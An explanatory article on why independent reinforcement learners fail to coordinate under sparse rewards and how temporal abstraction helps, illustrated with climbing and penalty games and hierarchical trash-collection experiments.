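# Why independent reinforcement learners fail to coordinate under sparse rewards, and how temporal abstraction helps

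## Independent learners, rare rewards and longer time scales: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time and share one reward. The simplest approach is to use independent learners, each of which runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent learners often do well, but they can fail badly when the reward comes only after a long run of correct actions. One proposed remedy is temporal abstraction, in which agents choose among courses of action that last many time steps.

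### The team's task

A simple example has two robots in a small room divided into squares, with two cans on the floor and two bins. At each time step, a robot can move one square up, down, left or right, stay where it is, pick up a can, or put one down. These seven primitive actions are the smallest the environment accepts. The team receives a reward of 0.5 when a can lands in a bin and nothing otherwise. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built trash-collection tasks of this kind in *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction*.

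The reward here is sparse. Suppose the nearest can is five moves away and a bin lies five moves beyond it. With the pick-up and the put-down, the shortest delivery takes twelve actions. A robot choosing uniformly at random among seven actions has one chance in 7¹², or about 13.8 billion, of producing any particular sequence of twelve. The true odds of a delivery are better, because several routes are equally short and a robot with a hundred steps can also deliver a can by a longer route. But if it picks up a can, it will choose put-down after seven steps on average, probably nowhere near a bin.

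The usual formal model is the Markov game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. As Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, set it out, a game has these parts (with n for the number of agents):

- a set of states S, where a state is a full description of the situation, such as the position of every robot and can;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
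- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) leads from state s to state s′;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, **a**) for each agent.

The game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function. Each agent then tries to maximise the same discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

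In that definition every agent sees the whole state. Real robots seldom do, so the partially observable version gives each agent a private observation. An agent might see the squares near it but not what its teammate is carrying, and it may need to remember what it has seen. Private observations make the problem far harder in the worst case. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem for a single agent that sees everything, but essentially doubly exponential time for a team with private observations.

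A single controller that treats the team as one large agent has to choose among all its joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has |A| actions, the team has |A|ⁿ joint actions. Two robots with seven actions each have 49 joint actions, and ten have more than 282 million. Centralised learning can go wrong even with two agents. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that centralised learners sometimes ended up with one useful agent and one "lazy" one. Once the first agent had learned to do the job, the second's exploration mostly interfered with it and lowered the team's reward, so the second learned to do little.

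### Q-learning, alone and in a team

Q-learning is the algorithm underneath many of these systems. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

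The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, and the learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. The agent commonly explores with an epsilon-greedy policy, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value.

Sparse rewards stall this rule. If every estimate starts at zero and r is zero, the bracket is zero, so no estimate changes until the first can lands in a bin. Even then, in the plain tabular form, only the value of that last put-down rises. The next time the robot passes that way, the value of the preceding action rises, and the increase spreads back towards the start one step per visit.

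A table of Q-values is impractical for images or large rooms. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state or observation and outputs a value for every action. Training reduces the squared difference between the two estimates in the update rule. The standard design stabilises training in two ways. It computes the fresher estimate with a copy of the network that is updated only periodically. It also stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it.

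Independent Q-learning runs one such learner per agent. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on hunters chasing randomly moving prey across a grid. When one hunter could capture prey alone, sharing policies or experience sped up learning, but independent hunters eventually performed just as well. When a capture required two hunters beside the prey, hunters that could sense their partner or receive their partner's observations started slowly but reached a level of performance that independent hunters never did. However, this extra information enlarges each agent's state space, which Tan points out can grow exponentially with the number of other agents it must track.

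Much of the appeal of independent learning is that each agent has far fewer values to learn. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 Q-values per state across a team of independent learners, compared with 6⁷, or 279,936, for a learner that tracks joint actions. Independent learners also need no communication and can use any single-agent algorithm. If the agents must learn in the field, with no earlier phase in which someone can pool their data, independent learning may be the only option.

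What they give up is a stable world to learn about. Leave states aside for a moment and consider a single decision. An independent learner's estimate for its own action tends towards an average over whatever its teammates happen to do:

Qᵢ(aᵢ) ≈ Σ P(a₋ᵢ) R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions and P for how often they take them. Amato gives the full version, with histories and future rewards. P changes as the teammates learn. A robot that heads for the left-hand can may earn a high reward this week and a low one next week because the other robot has started going there too, even though nothing in the room has changed. This is called non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption behind the proof that single-agent Q-learning converges. It is still an open question which conditions would restore convergence for a team.

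The shared reward is also a noisy signal. If one robot bumps into a wall just as its teammate delivers a can, the update will credit the collision for the reward. Exploration adds more noise as the team grows. If each agent takes a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1, that is 19 per cent for two agents and 65 per cent for ten. Replay buffers can make matters worse, because they hold transitions from when the teammates behaved differently and because each agent draws a separate sample. Amato reports that some early work on deep independent learners disabled replay because performance was better without it.

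The main alternative is centralised training, in which the learning algorithm can use information from all the agents, including their observations and actions. In the most common form, each agent acts only on its own observations once training ends.

QMIX, a method of this kind, learns a Q-function for each agent and a network that combines their values into one for the team, constrained so that raising an agent's value never lowers the team's. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can move them. In its independent form, IPPO, each agent estimates future reward from its own observations, whereas in MAPPO the network that makes this estimate uses information from the whole team during training. Standard versions of IPPO are still partly centralised, because all the agents share one network.

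### Two ways to fail

A team of independent learners can perform poorly for two different reasons. The first is that it may never receive a reward. The robots wander, no can lands in a bin, and every estimate stays at its initial value. Coordination is not yet the problem, because no experience has shown one joint action to be better than another. Amato asks, "If agents never experience good behavior, how can they learn about it?"

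Independent learners can also receive plenty of rewards and still settle on joint behaviour that is worse than it need be. In one of the trash-collection tasks, the two robots earn 1 if both cans go into the upper bin, 0.5 if both go into the lower bin, and 0.1 if they use different bins. If both have learned to use the lower bin, a robot that switches alone reduces the reward from 0.5 to 0.1, so neither has any reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing alone. The team can reach the higher reward only if both robots switch together. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats such suboptimal equilibria as the main problem for independent learners, and notes that teammates' exploration makes the problem worse.

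Whether a pair falls into the trap depends on how its robots initially choose. Let p be the probability that a robot's teammate uses the upper bin. The upper bin is worth p + 0.1(1 − p) to the robot and the lower bin 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p), so the upper bin looks better once p exceeds about 0.31. Robots that start by choosing at random have p = 0.5, so they should find the better bin. But if a mismatch penalises the agent attempting the best action much more than the one playing safe, the threshold rises above 0.5 and learners drift towards the safe action, a tendency called relative overgeneralisation.

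The two failures can occur separately. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) lists "sub-optimal equilibria" as the main difficulty in two small matrix games that give a reward at every step, and "sparse reward" as the main difficulty in a simulated warehouse where robots receive no reward until they deliver a requested shelf. A team's learning curve gives a first hint of which problem it has. A score that rises and then levels off below the best possible suggests a poor equilibrium, while one that stays at zero suggests that the team did not find the reward. However, the curve would look much the same if the team found the reward once or twice but could not do so again.

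### Choosing goals instead of steps

Temporal abstraction means choosing among courses of action that last many time steps. For example, a person crossing a room decides to go to the door without planning each step. In reinforcement learning, such a course of action is called an option or a macro-action, and it has its own policy and its own rule for when to stop. A flat learner instead uses a single policy to pick every primitive action.

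A two-level hierarchy splits the work. The high-level policy chooses a goal, such as reaching a can. The low-level policy then chooses primitive actions until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time, and the high level chooses again. The low level learns from an intrinsic reward, which the algorithm itself pays for reaching the goal, while the high level learns from the team's reward. The twelve-step delivery now looks like this:

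| Goal chosen at the high level | Primitive actions at the low level | Intrinsic reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to can | right, right, up, up, up | 1 on arrival | 0 |
| Pick up | pick-up | none needed | 0 |
| Move to bin | left, down, down, down, left | 1 on arrival | 0 |
| Put down | put-down | none needed | 0.5 |

At the high level, the task takes four decisions. With two cans and two bins, there are six goals to choose from. A robot that picks goals at random delivers a can in its first four choices with probability 2/6 × 1/6 × 2/6 × 1/6, or one in 324, provided that its low-level policies already work and its teammate has not taken the can. The low level has to learn those policies first, but each covers a short task with a reward at the end. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) explains that, in general, the agent has more tasks to learn, but each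 needs a shorter sequence of actions.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, distinguish several benefits that this example combines. Subgoals are easier to reach than the final goal, an agent committed to one moves purposefully instead of jittering, and when a reward arrives, the agent has only a few decisions to credit for it. The paper also describes drawbacks. The best policy can always be written in primitive actions, so a fixed set of skills can't improve on it and may rule it out, and a hierarchy poorly suited to the task can slow learning. In the trash room, much of the gain comes from the person who wrote the list of goals and already knew that cans and bins were what mattered.

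Tang and colleagues reported in 2018 that independent deep Q-learners, which earned almost no reward as flat learners, came close to the best possible score on some trash-collection tasks once they had a hierarchy of this kind. Shorter sequences help a team find its first reward, but their effect on the other failure is harder to predict. The robots still learn side by side at the high level, each treating the other as part of the environment, so they can still choose the same can or settle on the lower bin, just as flat learners can. They have fewer decisions to coordinate, and Amato credits early work on hierarchical teams with showing that coordination is easier at an abstract level. But their goals need not end at the same moment, so one robot may have to choose its next goal while the other is still pursuing a goal that the first cannot see.

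## Climbing and penalty games: coordination can fail when rewards are frequent

A team in the trash room can fail because it never delivers a can. To study poor coordination without that complication, researchers use games that last a single step and give a payoff every time. Two players simultaneously choose an action, both receive the payoff for that pair of actions, and then they play again. With three actions each, there are only nine pairs, and random play covers them all in about 25 rounds on average, so the best pair is easy to find. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the two best-known games of this type in 1998, and ordinary independent learners can fail to settle on the best payoff in either.

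### The climbing game

Both players receive the number in the cell where their choices meet:

| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row player: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row player: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The highest payoff is 11, which the players get when both choose A. But A is risky, because both players receive −30 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Action C never yields less than 0.

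At first each partner chooses roughly at random, and an independent learner values each action at its average reward over the partner's choices. The row player's averages are −6.33 for A, −7.67 for B and 3.67 for C. The column player's are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore come to prefer C, which gives them a shared reward of 5.

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) explain in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the pair then climbs. Once the row player nearly always chooses C, the column player can earn 6 with B instead of 5 with C, so it switches. The row player can now earn 7 with B instead of 6 with C, so it switches too. The climb ends there because a player that tries A alone earns −30 instead of 7.

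Suppose the column player chooses A with probability q and B otherwise. The row player's expected payoff is then 11q − 30(1 − q) from A and 6(1 − q) from C, so A is the better choice only if q exceeds 36/47, or about 0.77. In the trash room with two bins, the corresponding threshold was 0.31, well below the probability of 0.5 under random play.

The drift towards C is called relative overgeneralisation. Matignon and colleagues identify games prone to it by comparing the lowest payoffs that can result when one player deviates alone from each pair of actions. The lowest is −30 for (A, A) and 0 for (C, C), so they say that (C, C) "shadows" the better pair. Their independent Q-learners ended on (A, A) in only 16 per cent of 500 trials, even with the exploration schedule tuned for the best results.

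A similar pattern appeared in a hunt lasting many steps, in which two predators on a 10 × 10 grid received 10 each for a joint capture and −50 if they collided or if one attacked without support. Of the four kinds of learner that Matignon and colleagues compared in their survey, independent Q-learners made the fewest captures and received the fewest penalties. This fits a retreat to safe actions, although the researchers say exploration also contributed because it kept disrupting what the predators had learned.

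### The penalty game

The penalty game has two equally good outcomes and an adjustable penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row player: B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row player: C | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and C each average (10 + k)/3, and B averages 2/3, so B has the higher average when k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30, so the safe action, B, has a much higher average even though it can never earn more than 2.

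When k is 0, the safe action has no such advantage, but the players still have to agree on A or C, which are equally good for both. If each picks one of the two at random, they match only half the time. Similarly, two robots facing two equally near cans can divide the work either way, but they must choose the same division.

This is the easier problem. Matignon and colleagues found that every algorithm they tried solved the game with k = 0 in every trial, including plain independent Q-learning, which has no rule for choosing between equals. They suspect that the players coordinate because exploration is gradually reduced. If one player chooses A more often, A gives the other a higher average reward, and the pair can settle once random choices become rare. Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller published in 2000, has an explicit rule for choosing between equals. A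 player keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher value, so the players stick with the first good pair they find.

### Teammates' exploration as noise

If both players use an epsilon-greedy policy, the exploration rate ε also determines how far up the climbing game they get. When the row player prefers C, the column player's average reward is 6 − 11.67ε for B and 5 − 3.33ε for C, so B is better only if ε is below 0.12. The row player then moves from C to B only if ε is below about 0.08. At the common setting of 0.1, the column player switches to B but the row player stays with C, so the pair should settle on the cell worth 6.

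The players would do better if they explored less, but they can't stop before they have learned anything. A random action adds noise to one reward, and the partner may also adapt to it as though it were a lasting change, which forces the first player to adapt in turn. Matignon and colleagues call this vicious circle the alter-exploration problem.

The usual answer is to explore a lot at first and less later, and the details of the schedule matter a great deal. In the penalty game with k = −100, Matignon and colleagues controlled exploration with a "temperature" that started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor after every round. Higher temperatures make choices more random. After 3,000 rounds, the share of trials that ended on a best pair was:

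| Factor applied each round | Trials ending on a best pair |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the players stop exploring before their estimates are reliable. At 0.998, they are still exploring a good deal at the end, when the temperature is about 12. A designer could not work out in advance from the payoffs that 0.997 was the factor to choose.

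Rewards become less informative as teams grow. In a multiplayer penalty game, Matignon and colleagues made the safe reward random, so players had to distinguish luck from the effects of one another's behaviour. Independent Q-learners found a best joint action in 100 per cent of trials with two players and 98 per cent with three, but in only 6 per cent with four.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) found a similar decline in teams trained to reach a single goal on grids from 8 to 32 squares wide. The share of episodes in which every agent arrived was high only on small, thinly populated grids, and it dropped towards zero as the grids became more crowded. Yamaguchi attributes the drop largely to non-stationarity, but the experiment can't isolate that cause. Larger grids also make the goal harder to find, and all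 the agents shared one network, so they were not fully independent. Episodes also ended once the total reward reached 0.8 per agent, which a large team could achieve before its last members had arrived.

### Learning less from bad outcomes

If a bad payoff often reflects the partner's mistake, a learner can give it less weight. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, does this by raising estimates at rate α and lowering them at a smaller rate β. It is the same as ordinary Q-learning when β equals α, and it never lowers an estimate when β is zero.

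A calculation for the climbing game shows the effect. Let β be a tenth of α, and let the partner choose at random. The row player's estimate Q for action A settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q − 0) + (Q + 30)]

This gives Q = 6.67, compared with an average of −6.33. The same calculation gives 3.33 for B and 5.42 for C, so the row player now prefers A. The column player also prefers A. Both prefer A only if β is less than about a seventh of α.

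Lenient learning instead reduces leniency over time. A lenient learner ignores a downward correction with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a temperature for each action in each situation. When K and T are both 1, it ignores 63 per cent of downward corrections. T falls each time the learner takes that action in that situation, so the learner ignores more downward corrections while its partner is still exploring, and its estimate later moves towards an unbiased average.

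Forgiving low payoffs leads learners to overvalue actions whose payoffs are random. Suppose (B, B) pays either 14 or 0 with equal chance, averaging 7. A hysteretic learner with β at a tenth of α will value B at about 12.7 if its partner keeps choosing B. That is more than the 11 it could earn from (A, A), so a pair that settles on (B, B) has no reason to switch. In this version of the game, Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learners still reached (A, A) in 82 per cent of trials, down from 100 per cent with fixed payoffs. Distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate, did so in 7 per cent. When every payoff was random, hysteretic learners never succeeded. A method that also tracked how often each action brought its highest payoff succeeded in 58 per cent of trials, but it works only in one-step games.

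Palmer and colleagues tested both remedies with deep Q-networks in a longer game. Two firemen cross a grid, and each picks up one piece of equipment, which he cannot swap. The episode ends when both are beside a fire. Explosives, extinguishers and fire blankets replace A, B and C. Two explosives give a reward of 0.8, two extinguishers 0.6 and two blankets 0.4, while an explosive paired with an extinguisher gives −1. All other steps give no reward. In one layout, the firemen choose their equipment in a shared area, where each can see what the other has taken. In the other, they choose in separate rooms.

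With fixed payoffs, sufficiently optimistic learners succeeded even in separate rooms. Lenient learners and hysteretic learners with β at half of α moved towards explosives, while hysteretic learners with β at 0.9 of α mostly drifted to the blankets. Random payoffs drew the more optimistic hysteretic learners towards worse equipment. Lenient learners did well in the shared area, but in separate rooms they struggled when all the payoffs were random, and they had little success when ten wandering civilians blocked the way. Lucky payoffs misled them if their leniency faded slowly, but penalties pushed them back towards safe equipment if it faded quickly.

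Palmer and colleagues proposed discarding whole episodes instead. For each type of equipment, the agent keeps a range of rewards it associates with good coordination and doesn't train on episodes that score below that range. These agents mostly settled on explosives in both layouts, even with random payoffs. But the designers had to specify in advance that equipment was the choice that mattered, much as the designer of a hierarchy supplies a list of goals.

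### Independent Q-learning in 2026

All these remedies leave each learner unaware of its partner's action. Learning a value for every joint action might be a more direct solution, but it did not improve coordination when Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) tested it with two predators chasing two prey in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*. Independent predators each had a table of values for their own five actions, while centrally trained predators shared one table for all 25 joint actions. After 200,000 episodes, the centrally trained predators took up to 18.2 more steps than the independent ones to make two captures.

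This is partly because each predator averaged the joint values over its partner's five actions and took the action with the highest average. In the climbing game, a player that did this would choose C even if it knew that (A, A) gives a reward of 11. Claus and Boutilier found in 1998 that learners with joint-action tables often did little better than independent ones, for much the same reason.

When both predators instead took the best joint action in the table, capture time fell from 40.8 to 23.7 steps on a 5 × 5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina. The change did not help in any setting on an 8 × 8 grid. In 80 to 94 per cent of their visits to a state, the predators had never tried the joint action that their table ranked highest. Untried actions ranked highest because every estimate started at zero and most rewards were negative. Atif and colleagues suggest that acting on the best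 joint action may help only where the team has already tried the joint actions, but they did not test this explanation directly. Their task can't measure how much central learning helps when teamwork is essential, because one predator could catch prey alone.

Taking turns poses a different coordination problem, and independent Q-learners did worse at it than random players. In the game that Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, studied, several agents race for a prize. A lone winner receives 100, a partial tie pays much less, and if everyone arrives together nobody gets anything. The main measure of turn-taking is 1 when each agent wins exactly once in every run of n episodes, where n is the number of agents. The agents in these tests could tell who had won the previous episode:

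| Agents | Independent Q-learning | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The scores rose early in training and then fell as exploration faded. The learned policies spread wins less evenly than random play does. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an agent that gives way benefits only several episodes later, if at all, and that its rivals keep changing in the meantime.

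However, these agents were self-interested, and the rewards did not favour taking turns, since the total would be the same whether one agent always won alone or the agents rotated perfectly. The low scores are therefore evidence of poor turn-taking, but they do not by themselves show that the total reward was low. The learners did also collect less reward than random players, reaching at most 67.7 per cent of the maximum, compared with 81.8 per cent for two random players.

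*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes looking for miscoordination before running a team at length, by measuring how much the agents' Q-values disagree. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same future return. If one agent values its best action at 100 and its teammate values its own at 20, either at least one estimate is wrong or the two agents have different information. The method adds up these differences across all pairs of agents at the start of an episode and flags the starting states with the largest totals.

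For independent Q-learners in a task where one agent tells another which landmark to visit, 11.4 per cent of flagged episodes failed, compared with 5.0 per cent of randomly chosen ones. When two agents had to cover two landmarks, the figures were 8.5 and 5.0 per cent. The signal gave no advantage in a zombie-fighting game, where starting positions had almost no influence on the result, or in a coin-collecting game.

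Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest that the same team normally earned. This measure can't identify a consistently mediocre team, and neither can the Q-values. Two players who have settled on (B, B) in the climbing game both expect 7 and get 7, which is 4 less than the best payoff.

### What longer actions could change

Temporal abstraction cannot help in a one-step game because there are no longer sequences of actions to group together. An option that chooses A and then stops is equivalent to A, so a high-level policy would face the same nine payoffs. Independent hierarchical learners would start at C and climb to a payoff of 7, as flat learners do.

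The firemen's game takes many steps, so temporal abstraction can apply to it. If each agent chose among three options, which were to fetch the explosive, the extinguisher or the blanket and then go to the fire, it would make one decision instead of dozens and reach the final reward far more often while learning. But that one decision is still the climbing game. With a partner that chooses at random, the explosive averages −0.07 for either fireman, while the blanket averages 0.13 for one and 0.30 for the other. The hierarchy would bring the agents to this payoff problem sooner but would not solve it for them.

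Options could still remove some of the noise. Palmer and colleagues distinguish exploration in single moves, such as a wrong turn, from exploration that changes the course of the whole episode, such as picking up different equipment. A reliable low-level policy would prevent most wrong turns, but agents would still have to try different equipment through their high-level policies, and each attempt could end in a penalty.

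When the agents choose also matters. In the shared pickup area, one fireman could wait to see which item the other took and then choose the matching one. If both had to commit to an option before setting out, neither could do this, and the shared area would be no better than separate rooms.

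## Trash collection: independent Q-learners with and without a hierarchy

In 2018, Tang and colleagues compared independent learners with and without a hierarchy on three simulated trash-collection tasks. Other researchers had tried hierarchies on teams of trash-collecting robots almost two decades earlier, using tables of values instead of neural networks. The earlier experiments included some comparisons that the 2018 study lacks, such as a flat learner working alone.

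### Teams that share a task hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh (2001) gave every robot in a team the same breakdown of a job into subtasks. Their method extends MAXQ, the single-agent method in Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ divides a task into a hierarchy of smaller tasks, so that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

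In the team version, two robots in an office with three rooms and a corridor carry trash from two cans, T1 and T2, to a single dump. At the top of the hierarchy, a robot chooses which can to collect from. Collecting from a can involves navigating to it, picking up the trash, navigating to the dump and putting the trash down. Navigation uses primitive actions such as finding a wall and following it.

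Each robot learns a value for every combination of its own top-level subtask and its partner's. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2004), in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the value to robot 1 of collecting from T1, while robot 2 collects from T2, as

Q¹(root, s, T2, T1) = V¹(T1, s) + C¹(root, s, T2, T1)

Here V is robot 1's expected reward while it collects from T1. The completion value, C, is its expected reward from the rest of the job, and only C depends on robot 2. This split is an approximation, because robot 1's trip would also be worth less if robot 2 got to T1 first.

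Each robot knows which subtask its partner is carrying out, so these robots are not independent learners. But they ignore each other below the top level, which greatly reduces how much they have to learn. A flat learner that tracked both robots would have to handle about 240,000 states, compared with 1,116 for a robot working alone. In the hierarchical version, each robot tracks its own position and uses its partner's subtask as a rough guide to where the partner is.

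When a robot finishes a subtask, it immediately chooses another while its partner carries on, which is called asynchronous termination. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan also describe two synchronous schemes. In one, robots that finish early wait for the rest. In the other, all robots drop their current subtasks as soon as one finishes. Both schemes need a central mechanism to synchronize the robots.

The two robots learned to take one can each. In *Hierarchical Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the master's thesis behind the 2001 paper, Makar (2000) reported that this almost halved the steps a single robot needed. The single robot could already do the whole job, so the gain came from dividing the work, not from finding a reward that had been out of reach. Makar also tested robots that tracked each other's exact state as well as each other's current subtask. They learned in much the same way,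 so the subtask seems to have been all they needed to know about each other.

### Four vehicles in a factory

A larger test used four automated vehicles that carried parts from a warehouse to four machines and brought finished assemblies back. A flat learner would have to distinguish about 940 million states, even if it tracked the position of only one vehicle. With the hierarchy, a navigation subtask depends only on the vehicle's location, which has 100 possible values. The top-level subtask of delivering a part to a machine has 7,200 possible states.

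With room for only one part at each station, a flat Q-learner controlling one vehicle was delivering 0.07 assemblies per minute after 70,000 simulated seconds. A single vehicle with the hierarchy delivered 2.6 per minute. Neither had teammates, so poor coordination can't explain the difference.

The improvement can't all be attributed to temporal abstraction either, because the hierarchy also let each subtask ignore most of the factory. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich treats this state abstraction as a separate technique and gives five conditions under which it can be combined with MAXQ. The comparison between the two vehicles therefore measures the combined effect of making longer-lasting decisions and using less information about the factory.

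The researchers then compared two kinds of four-vehicle team to test coordination. In one, the vehicles knew one another's current subtasks. In the other, "selfish" vehicles used the same hierarchy without this information, which makes them close to hierarchical independent learners. The selfish vehicles learned slightly faster at first but ended up delivering less. Two or more would choose the same job, and after the first finished it, the others might wait a long time because the stations held only a few parts. The gap was wider when driving and loading took longer.

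The selfish vehicles found rewards without difficulty, but the hierarchy did not stop them from making conflicting choices. Makar suggests sharing rewards among the vehicles as future work, so the two teams in the thesis apparently differed in the information their vehicles had, not in how they were rewarded.

When the vehicles also coordinated at the navigation level by learning joint values for it, they learned considerably more slowly and the final result was no better. This was partly because the factory's one-way lanes left little to coordinate on the road.

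Finding out what teammates are doing may have a cost. *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar, 2006) let the agent decide, just before each choice of subtask, whether to incur this cost to learn its teammates' subtasks. If it did not, it chose as a selfish agent would.

Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2003) acknowledge in *Extending Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time, Average-Reward, and Multi-Agent Models* that the method has no specific remedy for non-stationarity. Makar adds that success depends on giving the team a good hierarchy to begin with.

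### A deep hierarchy for one agent

Tang and colleagues took their two-level design from a single-agent method, hierarchical-DQN (h-DQN). *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) builds h-DQN from two deep Q-networks, one for each level, with separate replay buffers. The low-level network takes the goal as part of its input, so it can serve every goal, and what it learns about one goal can help with another.

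Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea on a row of six squares, using tables instead of networks. The agent starts on the second square, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. The agent then receives 1 if it has visited the sixth square and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time.

Ordinary Q-learning settled on going straight to the exit for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical learner, which could choose any square as its goal, averaged about 0.13 per episode. The best possible average is 0.208, which an agent would get by always trying to move right until it reached the sixth square. It would get there in one episode in five.

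An agent moving at random would reach the sixth square about once in 121 episodes, so the ordinary learner probably received the large reward occasionally during early exploration. But at a learning rate of 0.00025, each success would have changed its estimates very little. A lone learner can therefore settle for a small, safe reward even without a teammate's influence.

The second test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders and cross a room to fetch a key before earning any points. A flat DQN scored 0. The hierarchical version learned to collect the key, worth 100 points, and open a door, worth another 300. It had considerable help from a custom object detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built to propose goals such as the key, the doors and the ladders. They also trained the low level for about 2.3 million steps with randomly chosen goals before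 training both levels together for another 2 million.

### The three grid tasks

Tang and colleagues gave each of two robots an h-DQN and let them learn side by side. The tasks were:

| Task | Grid | Time limit | Reward | Deliveries needed for any reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 11 × 11 | 100 steps | 0.5 for each can delivered | One |
| Ring | 11 × 11 | 100 steps | 0.5 for each can delivered | One |
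| Coordination | 15 × 7 | 50 steps | 1 if both cans go into the upper bin, 0.5 if both go into the lower bin, 0.1 if they go into different bins | Two |

All three use the seven primitive actions listed earlier. An impossible action, such as walking into a wall or putting down a can the robot isn't holding, wastes a time step. In Room and Ring, the reward description could mean either that both robots receive 0.5 for each delivery or that only the robot making the delivery does. Either way, a robot can earn a reward without help.

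Each robot sees the whole grid, divided into layers that show the two robots, the cans, the bins and the walls, so a failure to coordinate can't be caused by one robot being unable to see the other. But the robots don't see each other's current goals.

### How the hierarchical learner works

Each robot repeats the same cycle:

1. The high-level policy looks at the grid and chooses a goal. It can send the robot to a particular can or bin, or choose one of two operations that take a single step, pick-up and put-down.
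2. If the goal is a place, the low-level policy chooses primitive actions. Its input is the grid plus an extra layer that marks the position of the goal.
3. After each primitive action, the algorithm gives the low-level policy an intrinsic reward of 1 if the robot has reached the goal and −0.01 if it has not.
4. Once the robot reaches the goal or has spent 15 steps trying, the algorithm adds up the task rewards that came in meanwhile. It stores the whole stretch as one high-level transition, and the high-level policy chooses again.

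The robots finish their goals at different times, so termination is asynchronous.

The intrinsic reward favours short routes. With the low-level discount factor of 0.9, a five-step route to a can has a value of 0.62 at the start, which is 0.656 for the discounted arrival minus 0.034 for the four steps before it. A seven-step route has a value of 0.48. The low-level policy can learn this difference without either robot delivering a can.

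### Learning from decisions of different lengths

The high level needs a modified version of Q-learning, because the ordinary update assumes that decisions are one time step apart, while a goal may take from 1 to 15 steps. The standard model for decisions separated by varying amounts of time is the semi-Markov decision process, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to extend the usual notion of actions to options.

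Suppose that a robot chooses goal g when its observation is o. The goal lasts τ steps, and the robot's observation is then o′. Q-learning moves the estimate Q(o, g) towards the target

y = R + γ^τ maxₘ Q(o′, m)

where R is the reward received while the robot pursued g, and m ranges over the goals it could choose next. The exponent τ ensures that a slow goal costs more than a quick one.

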